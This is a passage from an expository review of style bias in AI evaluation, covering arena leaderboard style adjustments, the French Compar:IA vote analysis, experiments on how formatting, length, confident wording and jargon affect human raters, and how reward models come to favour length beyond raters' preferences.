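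Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the search ranking went back to the ordinary formula by default, because style had different effects in search. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, which is easy to defend because position cannot make an answer better. The other removes an advantage for models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier replies. This advantage is less clearly a bias. LMArena had found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the previous winning reply came from another Gemini model, but they may be better at continuing such conversations. It is similarly unclear whether an advantage for longer answers is a bias.

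Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful work, but acknowledges that something unmeasured may explain the pattern. A version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from 2nd to 7th place after adjustment for loading time alone. Scale AI also found that extended reasoning helped Claude models on harder prompts, so the adjustment may have removed some credit for better answers along with any credit for slowness.

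### The French arena

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did a much fuller analysis of Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened in October 2024. They studied 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 votes each. In 11% of cases the conversation had continued after the vote, so they reconstructed the text users could see when they voted. They then measured 13 features: five kinds of formatting, length, and seven properties of the language, such as readability and variety of vocabulary.

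They report each result as the change in the odds of winning that goes with a lead of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in a feature. A 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into one of about 54 to 46. The estimate for bold text depends heavily on what else is in the formula:

| Included in the formula besides bold | Change in odds for a lead in bold |
| --- | --- |
| Model identity | +27.0% |
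| Model identity and the other formatting | +19.0% |
| Model identity, the other formatting, length and language | +11.0% |
| The other formatting, length and language, but not model identity | +29.1% |

The last two rows use the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. On those votes, the formatting-only estimate was 20.4%, so the drop to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the change of sample. Model identity made an even larger difference. Much of the raw link between bold and winning arose because models that win more often also tend to use more bold.

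The estimate for length was even less stable. It was largest when Zilinskas and colleagues first added length to the formatting features, and shrank to 8.3% once they added language features. It was 5.0% in votes on randomly chosen pairs of models. It was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones.

The type-token ratio, one of the language features, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it falls as a text grows. Holding it fixed means comparing answers of different lengths with the same ratio. Padding would normally lower the ratio, so the 8.3% does not estimate the effect of padding an answer. A version of the ratio calculated over 50-word stretches avoids this problem, and its estimate was steadier, at 16.8%. But technical terms also raise this version, so it may partly measure content.

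None of the 13 features records whether an answer was correct or complete. The drop in the estimate for bold from 20.4% to 11.0% shows that bold overlaps with other surface features, but not how much of the remaining 11.0% is due to content.

Bold also had a weaker link with winning in longer conversations. With all the features included, using more bold than the other model was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one prompt, but only 3.1% after two or more. The figure for variety of vocabulary fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible signs of organisation may influence voters more when they have little else to go on, and less once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. However, users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks. Bold may also be a better sign of a thorough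 answer to an opening question than of a good reply to a follow-up, which could produce the same pattern without any influence. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis and propose testing it by adding and removing formatting at random.

### Rankings and benchmarks

Adjusting for style changes some models' rankings a great deal. When the formula included only formatting, Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th. When it included all 13 features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while the company's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

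If these movements corrected a bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with benchmarks that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such benchmarks, using the same models for all three correlations in each row. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
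| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
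| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation in every comparison, and adjusting for everything lowered it in six of the seven. The differences are small compared with their uncertainty, and all the 95% intervals include zero. The seven results are also not independent, because many models appear in several rows. GPT-5.3, which moved a long way, is missing from the broadest comparison. The table does not support the idea that the adjusted ranking is a better measure of capability, but it is too imprecise to show that the adjusted ranking is a worse one.

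A clear drop in the correlation would still not have shown that voters ignore formatting. Suppose most voters cannot judge difficult mathematics but like bold text, and the models best at mathematics happen to use more of it. Their preference for bold text would then, by coincidence, bring the raw ranking closer to the mathematics benchmark, and removing its effect would lower the correlation.

### Swayed voters or better models

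Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. Alternatively, clear organisation may be one of the things that make a stronger model's answers better, and the adjustment then removes a sign of quality. They ran three checks and concluded that none could determine how much each explanation contributes.

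The correlation between models' average use of formatting and their ratings was 0.60 before adjustment and 0.46 after. Better models may use more formatting, but if voters like formatting, models that use more of it will get higher ratings even when they are no better. The ratings are not a separate measure of quality, because they are calculated from the votes whose causes are in question. The remaining correlation of 0.46 does not show that better models use more formatting, because the adjustment may have removed too little of formatting's influence on votes.

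Next, they divided the models into three tiers by raw rating. Using more bold text than the opposing answer was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. The association may be strongest in the bottom tier because voters rely more on appearance when both answers are poor, or because weak models' answers vary more in quality and the better ones use more bold. The tiers also depend on the votes, so heavy formatting may have lifted some models into a higher tier.

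The third check found a correlation of −0.98 between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating. This follows almost directly from the formula, because a model's raw strength is roughly its adjusted strength plus its usual weighted lead in style over its opponents. The adjustment removes that lead, so the models that format most must lose most, whatever the reason for the weights.

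Including model identity looks more promising because it allows for differences in average quality between models. This leaves the variation between answers from the same model. But those answers also vary in content, and a model may write more and use more bold when there is more to say.

To see the problem, suppose two models, X and Y, meet many times in both world A and world B. X writes the longer answer in 90% of the pairs. As before, the longer answer wins 74% of the time whichever model wrote it, so X wins 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 69% of the votes. This is a lead of about 140 points on the scale that arenas commonly use, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In both worlds, adding length to the formula gives an estimated weight of 1.05 for length and a difference in strength of exactly zero between X and Y.

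If accuracy is the target, the adjusted result is fair in world B, where X and Y are equally accurate and X won only by being longer. In world A, X is the more accurate model in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. Voters chose X for its accuracy, and style control has erased that advantage. The votes, lengths and model names are the same in both worlds, so nobody can work out from these alone which world they came from.

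### What would tell the worlds apart

The missing information can be stated exactly. Let p be the share of pairs in which the longer answer is also the more accurate one. In the invented datasets, the gap between the win rates of longer and shorter answers is

gap = length effect + (2p − 1) × accuracy effect

where each effect is the number of percentage points by which the feature changes an answer's chance of winning. In world A this gives 0 + 0.6 × 80 = 48 points. In world B it gives 48 + 0 × 42 = 48. The mixed dataset described earlier gives 24 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. An arena observes the 48 and none of the three quantities on the right.

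The most direct remedy is to check which answer is more accurate in a sample of pairs. About 1,000 pairs would be enough to distinguish world A, where the length bonus is zero, from world B, where it is 1.53. Arenas have more than enough votes for this but lack a good measure of content.

The measure has to be very good. Suppose a checker says which answer is more accurate and makes mistakes at random. The estimated length bonus then depends on how often the checker is right:

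| Checker is right | Length bonus in world A | Length bonus in world B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time (pure guessing) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.53 |

A checker who is right 80% of the time removes only a sixth of the false bonus in world A, and one who is right 95% of the time still leaves almost half of it. If a length bonus remains after adjusting for quality, it is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the measure of quality is nearly perfect. A smaller bonus after the adjustment does not rule out influence either, because the bonus also shrinks in the mixed dataset, where length does change many votes.

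Checkers whose mistakes favour long answers cause the opposite problem. If a checker in world B wrongly prefers the longer answer in 30% of the pairs where it is less accurate, and makes no other mistakes, the estimated bonus falls from 1.53 to 0.94 because some of the influence of length is attributed to accuracy. This is a particular risk when the checkers are language models, since they may have learned from people's votes to favour long answers.

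Questions with verifiable answers, such as sums or programs that either pass their tests or fail, would reduce both kinds of error. But two correct solutions can still differ in content, since the longer one may explain a step that the reader needed. A result for mathematics also might not hold for advice. The Compar:IA estimate for bold was 38.9% for advice and 16.3% for mathematics, with wide uncertainty for mathematics.

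Another approach is to look for changes in style that are unrelated to content. Scale AI noticed that some models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, often returned unformatted text through the API and tended to rank lower. This doesn't establish that formatting affected their rank, because o3 differs from its rivals in many other ways. If voters had seen the same model's answers with formatting in some weeks and without it in others, the change in its win rate would be good evidence of formatting's effect, provided that the model, its opponents and the voters stayed the same. Arena records seldom contain such a change by accident.

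Without one, an analyst who reads a style weight as an effect on voters must assume that when two given models answer the same prompt, the content of the longer or more heavily formatted answer is no better on average than usual for its model. LMSYS's own example of step-by-step reasoning is a reason to doubt this. A more modest approach is to report the length effect implied by each of several values of p and let readers decide which value is plausible.

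### Uses of an adjusted ranking

An adjusted ranking is still useful because it shows how much a model's position depends on the measured features of its style. For most comparisons, adjustment makes very little difference. Raw and formatting-adjusted ratings favoured different models in only 5.3% of the Compar:IA votes. When a model's position changes sharply, readers know that its rank depends on how the arena treats formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend that arenas publish both rankings and explain that adjusting for length may also remove credit for completeness.

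Adjustment can also discourage padding. If developers are guided by arena rankings, they may respond to a link between length and winning by making every answer longer. Padding gains them little in an adjusted ranking. In world B, the adjustment cancels roughly what the padding wins. In world A, padding wins no votes, and the adjustment still lowers the model's score. But adjustment also penalizes a developer whose answers are longer because they are more accurate, as happened with model X.

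## Experiments that change how an answer is presented

An experiment can compare two versions of the same answer, which vote records can't do. Zilinskas and colleagues could show only that bold text is correlated with winning in arena votes. If a researcher adds bold text to a finished answer and raters then choose it more often, the bold text caused the increase. This conclusion holds only if the content stays the same. Most published experiments don't fully meet this condition, particularly when they change length.

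### What "longer" can mean

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the short answer is "Canberra". A longer answer might add a fact, such as that parliament has met there since 1927, or an explanation, such as that Sydney is larger but is only the capital of New South Wales. It might instead add padding, as in "The capital city of the country of Australia is the city known as Canberra." Only the padding adds length without changing the content, so only a preference for the padded version would show that length itself sways raters.

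Experiments also differ in what participants do. In some, they choose the answer they prefer, as people do when they give preference labels. This captures the whole effect of a change but does not explain it, because the preferred version may contain more information, be easier to read, give a false impression of accuracy or just be more likeable. In other experiments, participants judge whether an answer is correct. These can detect a false impression of accuracy, but they do not show whether it would change which answer people prefer.

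### Confident wording

An early demonstration, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used hidden instructions to change the tone of five language models. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain answers, another for authoritative, persuasive ones, a third for simple language and a fourth for complex language. A baseline had no such instruction. The models produced 1,500 outputs by summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

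Three separate groups of raters judged these outputs. One scored overall quality from 1 to 5, one marked specific kinds of error, and one scored assertiveness and complexity. The last group's scores confirmed that the instructions had worked, although these raters also tended to see simple language as less assertive. Since the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

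| Hidden instruction | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters found fewer errors than the researchers did under every instruction, even though the raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They missed the most in authoritative outputs, where they found errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in cautious outputs. Complexity made little difference to how many errors raters reported.

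The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so 20.3% and 24.6% are roughly 12 and 14 outputs, which is too close to show that authoritative outputs contained more errors. Raters judged about 300 per instruction and found errors in only about 7 authoritative outputs and 12 baseline ones. The difference between authoritative and cautious outputs is better supported, but the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

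Hosking and colleagues dealt with this by excluding refusals from the main analysis. They also published results that included refusals, and their conclusions did not change much. Excluding refusals makes the remaining outputs easier to compare as texts, but it removes almost a quarter of the cautious group. If models refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious outputs would have had fewer errors for that reason alone. Comparing authoritative outputs with the baseline largely avoids this problem. The gap between what the researchers and the raters found was still wider for authoritative outputs (22.3 percentage points) than for the baseline (16.1).

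The content also varied, with cautious outputs tending to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction said that it did not know much about the subject and described ordinary gin, while under the authoritative instruction it gave a recipe. A rater who preferred the recipe would not have been responding to tone alone. The quality scores, which were lowest for cautious outputs, are therefore weak evidence that raters like confidence for its own sake. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine which caused which. The results on missed errors are better evidence because the researchers' own checks at least roughly account for differences in content.

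In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. Different people saw the same answer worded in different tones. The simplest versions were "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and the same sentence with "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each step down in expressed confidence lowered people's estimates, with strong statistical evidence for all three models tested.

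The false-impression path therefore exists for tone, but responding to confident wording isn't always a mistake. Such wording misleads raters when it doesn't match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had each model express all three levels of confidence regardless of how confident it was, so the wording was unrelated to whether an answer was right. They then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model gave to its answer. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

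Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no less true, and the guidelines told raters to judge facts independently of the request. Raters still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall opinion first, which then affects how they judge each detail. If so, an attractive layout could make an answer seem more accurate even to raters who are trying to judge accuracy separately, though this experiment did not vary layout.

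### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Steyvers and colleagues also varied length. Their long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and their short ones 24 to 34. The barest versions had about 9 words. People rated answers with short explanations as more likely to be correct than answers with none, and answers with long explanations as more likely still.

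The additional text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest versions. The statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the explanations. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time.

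The experiment shows that explanations can raise readers' belief in an answer without making their judgment more accurate. It does not show whether the same number of empty words would do so, because these longer texts added reasons. Giving reasons some weight is sensible, but they could be wrong even when the answer was right. One short explanation in the study correctly answers a physics question about two colliding carts, then supports the answer with the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions.

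A second experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), measured people's own answers. Explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' answers were correct. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. As in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's answers were longer because they included reasons, and the experiment measured the accuracy of people's judgments.

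In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a response length at which people notice errors best. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with a model's step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. For seven of the problems, the researchers left the reasoning intact but replaced the correct conclusion with a wrong one. Participants had to say whether each response was correct.

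| Length of response | Wrong responses judged correctly (95% interval) | Correct responses judged correctly (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Medium-length responses appear to help people catch errors, but the design cannot establish this. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of just over two per group, so one especially obvious contradiction among the medium-length responses could produce much of the difference. The statistical model accounted for differences in problem difficulty, but with so few problems it could not reliably separate difficulty from length. The intervals also overlap.

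Friedman and colleagues recommend that future studies write responses of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. Their own results measure how accurately people judge responses and do not measure which length people prefer. The results also show how often people accept a wrong conclusion, even one that contradicts the reasoning just above it.

### Preferring answers with more in them

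Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether people would choose a flawed answer over a sound but shorter one. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English. Where GPT-4 had not followed instructions, they edited the results by hand. The major errors were obvious, as in an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

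The 377 crowd workers compared 5,280 pairs of answers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of those pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into ratings on the scale that arenas use.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
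| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which implies that the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, and their ratings imply that the short answer would win about 69% of the time.

Experts still favored longer answers at least as much as crowd workers did. Averaged across all six kinds of answer, the longer version led by 154 points among experts and 93 among crowd workers. The expert figures come from few comparisons, and crowd workers often declared ties, which pulled their ratings closer together. Even so, the groups differed mainly in how they responded to errors. Major errors lowered the rating of a 100-word answer by 270 points among experts and only 66 among crowd workers.

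A 100-word answer can contain about twice as much advice as a 50-word one, so the length results may reflect a preference for more information and cannot show that anyone likes padding. The results on errors are clearer because they compare answers of the same length. They show that crowd workers gave factual accuracy little weight, whether they missed the errors or did not mind them.

Wu and Aji then asked people to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowd workers rated the long correct answers 93 points above the short correct ones, and experts rated them 140 points above, although neither version contained factual errors. This suggests that longer answers seem more accurate, but some people may have treated an incomplete answer as a less accurate one. Even when asked directly about accuracy, crowd workers rated short answers with major errors almost as high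 as short correct ones, at 955 and 963.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

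Their direct tests of this idea used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to concise ones, but it preferred an original answer to the same text repeated three times. This is evidence that repetition doesn't make GPT-4 favor an answer, but the result can't be applied to human judges.

In a separate human study, twenty-five researchers and technology professionals compared answers that GPT-4 had written under different instructions with its default answers. Answers written to be concise won 10.8% of the time, and answers written to be detailed won 61.6%. Hu and colleagues then replaced the default answers with others from the same range of lengths. The concise answers won 29.6% of these comparisons and the detailed ones 56.0%, so the gap shrank from 51 points to 26.

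The smaller gap does not measure how much of the original preference came from length alone. The length ranges were 200 words wide, and the comparison answers in the shortest range averaged 146 words, so a concise answer could still be much shorter than the comparison answer. The detailed answers also covered more aspects of each question. These results show that people prefer fuller answers, which is the more-information path. The human study had no padded version, so it could not test whether people prefer length itself.

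### Rewriting an answer without changing its content

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to changing style alone. They had GPT-4o answer short questions from Chatbot Arena, then told it to rewrite each answer to be longer or more structured without changing anything else. Other rewrites added jargon or made an answer more agreeable to a user who had expressed an opinion.

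A model that rewrites an answer may also polish it, which would give the rewrite an unfair advantage over the original. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used the method from *RATE* (2024), which rewrites each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Raters compare the two rewrites, so any general polish should affect both. When *RATE* applied the method to reward models, the estimated effects of length and other features differed significantly from those based on a single rewrite.

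For each feature, paid online participants in the United States and Britain compared 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair. They could call it a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and agreement rates in the paper, and exclude pairs without a clear winner.

| Feature added | Pairs with a clear winner | Version with the feature won | All three raters agreed |
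| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure, such as lists | 95 | 85 (89.5%) | 40 |
| Agreement with the user | 85 | About half | 19 |
| Length | 89 | 30 (33.7%) | 14 |
| Jargon | 91 | 19 (20.9%) | 29 |

Raters strongly preferred structure and disliked jargon. They also tended to reject the longer version, although all three agreed in only 14 of the 89 pairs. This is the most direct evidence here about lengthening an answer without trying to add information, and it goes against a general preference for longer answers.

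Majority votes make individual preferences look stronger than they are. If raters were all alike, voted independently and never called a tie, an 80% individual preference for structure would produce a majority for it in about 90% of pairs. The same calculation gives individual rates of about 39% for length and 29% for jargon. A preference label usually records one person's choice, so these individual rates are a better guide than the majority rates to what a reward model would learn from. The 80% rate for structure is close to the 82% rate at which the longer version wins in world B when the content is identical.

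The rewrites did not keep content perfectly fixed. In the paper's example, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol. It is also wordier and harder to read, so raters may have disliked the heavy prose more than the length. The instruction printed in the appendix for removing structure is also wrong. It tells the model to remove agreeable language, as in the test of agreement with the user. This may be only a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about how the researchers produced the plainer versions.

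The task may also have affected the results. Participants had instructions to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which could have made them notice structure more. Having to justify each choice could have made them less drawn to padding than a hurried arena visitor would be. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely, so the wording of a task can change what people reward.

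Comparing the experiment with existing preference data helps separate co-occurrence from influence. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, adding jargon to an answer made it lose about four times out of five. One explanation is that technical terms often accompany expertise that raters want, but put raters off when added for no reason. The experimental jargon was also extreme, with phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about exercise, and the raters and questions were different. Still, the reversal shows that a feature's win rate in existing data can be a misleading measure of its effect on raters.

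People preferred structured answers in both sources, choosing them in 65.5% of the existing pairs where only one answer had structure and in 89.5% of the experimental pairs. The experiment is evidence that formatting influences preference, but it doesn't show why. Lists may make an answer easier to read, make it look better researched, or simply appeal to people.

To narrow down why raters prefer lists, researchers could run a further experiment that tells them which claims in both versions are correct. If the preference disappeared, it probably came from a false impression of accuracy. If it remained, researchers could time how long people take to find a particular fact in each version. If people preferred the list even though they found the fact no faster in it, that would suggest they simply like lists.

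## How much of a reward model's bias comes from raters

When raters compared plain and structured versions of the same answer, they chose the structured one about nine times out of ten. A reward model trained on similar raters' choices should also favour lists. If it favours them more than the raters do, the excess must come from somewhere else. To measure that excess, the raters and the model must judge the same pairs, and both answers in each pair must have the same content. In world A, where raters ignore length, a reward model's whole length bonus is excess. In world B, a bonus of 1.53 matches the raters' preference, so only the part of a bonus above 1.53 would be excess.

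### How a model can favour length when raters do not

A reward model has to estimate quality from text, and it makes mistakes. If good answers tend to be long, length helps predict the quality that the model has misjudged. Training then gives length a positive weight because this improves the model's predictions of the votes.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates this mechanism. A hidden variable raises both the quality of an answer's content, C, and its length, L. The raters' preference is 2C plus random noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measure of C. An ordinary linear regression on these inputs gives length a weight of about 0.53, and well above zero in all 100 repetitions. Padding an answer would therefore raise its reward without making raters prefer it.

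The algebra of regression shows where the weight comes from. If the noise in the measure of C has variance s², then

weight on length = 2 × cov(C, L) × s² / [(var(C) + s²) × var(L) − cov(C, L)²]

The weight is zero if the model measures content perfectly (s² = 0) or if length and content are uncorrelated. If C and L each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the weight is 0.25 when s² is 0.25 and 0.57 when s² is 1, and it approaches 1 as s² grows. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so more data won't remove the weight unless it also helps the model measure content better.

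Fokoué's simulation assumes the co-occurrence case, in which raters ignore length. It shows that a reward model can acquire a length bias even when raters have none, but not that real reward models acquired theirs this way.

The invented worlds show what the mechanism adds when raters do respond to length. Suppose a reward model uses length and, like one of the imperfect checkers described earlier, can also tell which answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs. The table shows how often the longer of two answers with identical content wins, assuming the model recognises that the content is the same.

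| | Raters | Reward model | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 50% | 71% | 21 points |
| Mixed dataset | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
| World B | 82% | 76% | −6 points |

The excess is largest in world A, where length predicts accuracy best. In world B length doesn't predict accuracy, so the mechanism adds nothing. The shortfall there is another effect of the logistic curve's shape, and it would disappear if effects added up in percentage points. The three reward models behave almost alike even though the raters behave very differently, so testing only the model can't show how much of its bias came from raters.

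### Raters and models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared raters with four reward models on their rewritten pairs. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The figures for raters are majority choices, without ties.

| Feature added | Raters chose the version with it | Reward models chose it, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
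| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The models' preference exceeds the raters' by 26 points for length and 27 for jargon, but not for structure. Someone who tested only the models would have called them neutral about jargon and heavily biased towards lists. That would mislead a developer who wants to reproduce raters' choices, because the excess is in jargon and not in lists.

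A reward model picks the answer with the higher score however small the lead, which complicates the comparison with raters. If 80% of raters preferred the list in every pair, a faithful model would score the list higher every time and pick it in 100% of pairs. A faithful model's rate should therefore usually be further from 50% than the rate for the majority vote of three raters. This strengthens the results for length and jargon, because most raters rejected those versions and faithful models should have rejected them even more consistently. For structure, equal rates don't prove that models and raters had equally strong preferences.

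Reward models and raters can also choose a type of response at equal rates yet disagree about individual pairs. In pairs where one version agreed more with the user, the reward models and the raters each chose that version roughly half the time, but the models disagreed with the majority of raters in 40.6% of those pairs.

The excess for jargon fits the noisy-quality mechanism, because jargon correlated with winning in the Skywork data even though the experiment's raters disliked it. The excess for length is harder to explain, because Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training sample as in the experiment, where people tended to reject longer versions. The bias toward length may come from the language models that the reward models were built on. The training labels also came from different sources than the experiment's raters,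 and Skywork includes some pairs that researchers constructed, so part of the apparent excess could be a difference between the two sets of labels.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested more models but had no raters judge the same pairs. The study took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and compared the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. Across six open models, the version with lists won between 50% and 93.5% of comparisons, and the version with bold won between 37.5% and 99%. The paper treats 50% as unbiased, which suits a developer who wants formatting to have no effect, but a model at 93.5% for lists may be closer to raters' preferences than one at 50%. The wide spread shows that training data and methods matter, since a taste common to all raters would not produce such different models.

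### Style bias during training

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how style bias changes as reward models learn. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where users' votes determined the preferred answer. On pairs held back from training, longer answers tended to win the votes, but the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. The same was true of formatting, though both correlations were weaker than those for length. The gap between the models' correlations and the votes' tended to shrink with more training and larger models.

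The noisy-quality mechanism would produce this trend. The noise is fixed in Fokoué's simulation, but a neural network can learn to judge content better as it sees more pairs, so length improves its predictions less. More data can thus reduce the excess length bias, but it would not remove a preference for length that the voters actually had.

Wang and colleagues also split the pairs by which answer had won. Very early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. The 82% figure then stayed fairly stable, while the 57% figure rose slowly. A model that ignores length can also produce such a split, so the split doesn't prove that this model relied on length. In world A, a model that always picked the more accurate answer would agree with raters in 97% of the pairs won by the longer answer and in 69% of those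 won by the shorter one. Short answers win less often in world A, so a larger share of their wins are cases in which the rater picked the less accurate answer. The rise from 57% suggests that the model came to rely less on length, and it is better evidence than the size of the original split.

Tests made only of such exceptions have the same problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from real arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much formatting. In world B, the best possible predictor of the votes would get every such pair wrong, because the longer answer is always more likely to win.

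### Why a gap in correlations is only a rough measure

Correlations have a similar weakness. A perfectly faithful reward model, one that correctly identifies the more accurate answer and has learned both bonuses exactly, has zero excess. The table compares how length correlates with the votes and with this model's choices, assuming that the answers appear in random order.

| | Votes | Choices of a faithful model |
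| --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Mixed dataset | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| World B | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The gap is positive in two cases and negative in the third, although the model is faithful in all three. Votes vary by chance, but the model always picks the answer that raters are more likely to prefer. In world B that is always the longer answer, even if raters prefer it only 53% of the time, so the model picks the longer answer every time.

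Using the model's predicted probabilities instead of its choices would not help. In world A, a model that uses only length gives the longer answer a 74% chance of winning, which matches how often it wins. The gap would therefore be zero, even though the model's entire length bonus is excess.

A correlation also depends on which answers a researcher compares. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats a model's reliance on a feature as a property of the model, the chosen features and the set of answers together, and notes that estimates vary with who labels the answers. Averages over several features can also mislead. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with models' choices, and describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for models. That ratio obscures the main disagreement, which is that people tended to choose against the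 features while models tended to favor them. The average also obscures the finding that models did not favor structure more than people did.

The trend in *WorldPM* is more informative than the gap at any one point, because the pairs and votes stayed the same while the models changed. We can't work out how much excess correlation was left from the remaining gap, because nobody knows what correlation a faithful model would have had on those pairs.

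### Balanced data and small additions

In earlier work, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models rely on length much more than the raw labels suggest. Across eight answers to each prompt, the average correlations between length and reward were 0.55 to 0.72, although the training labels favoured longer answers only slightly. They then balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length.

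| Training data | Correlation with length, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
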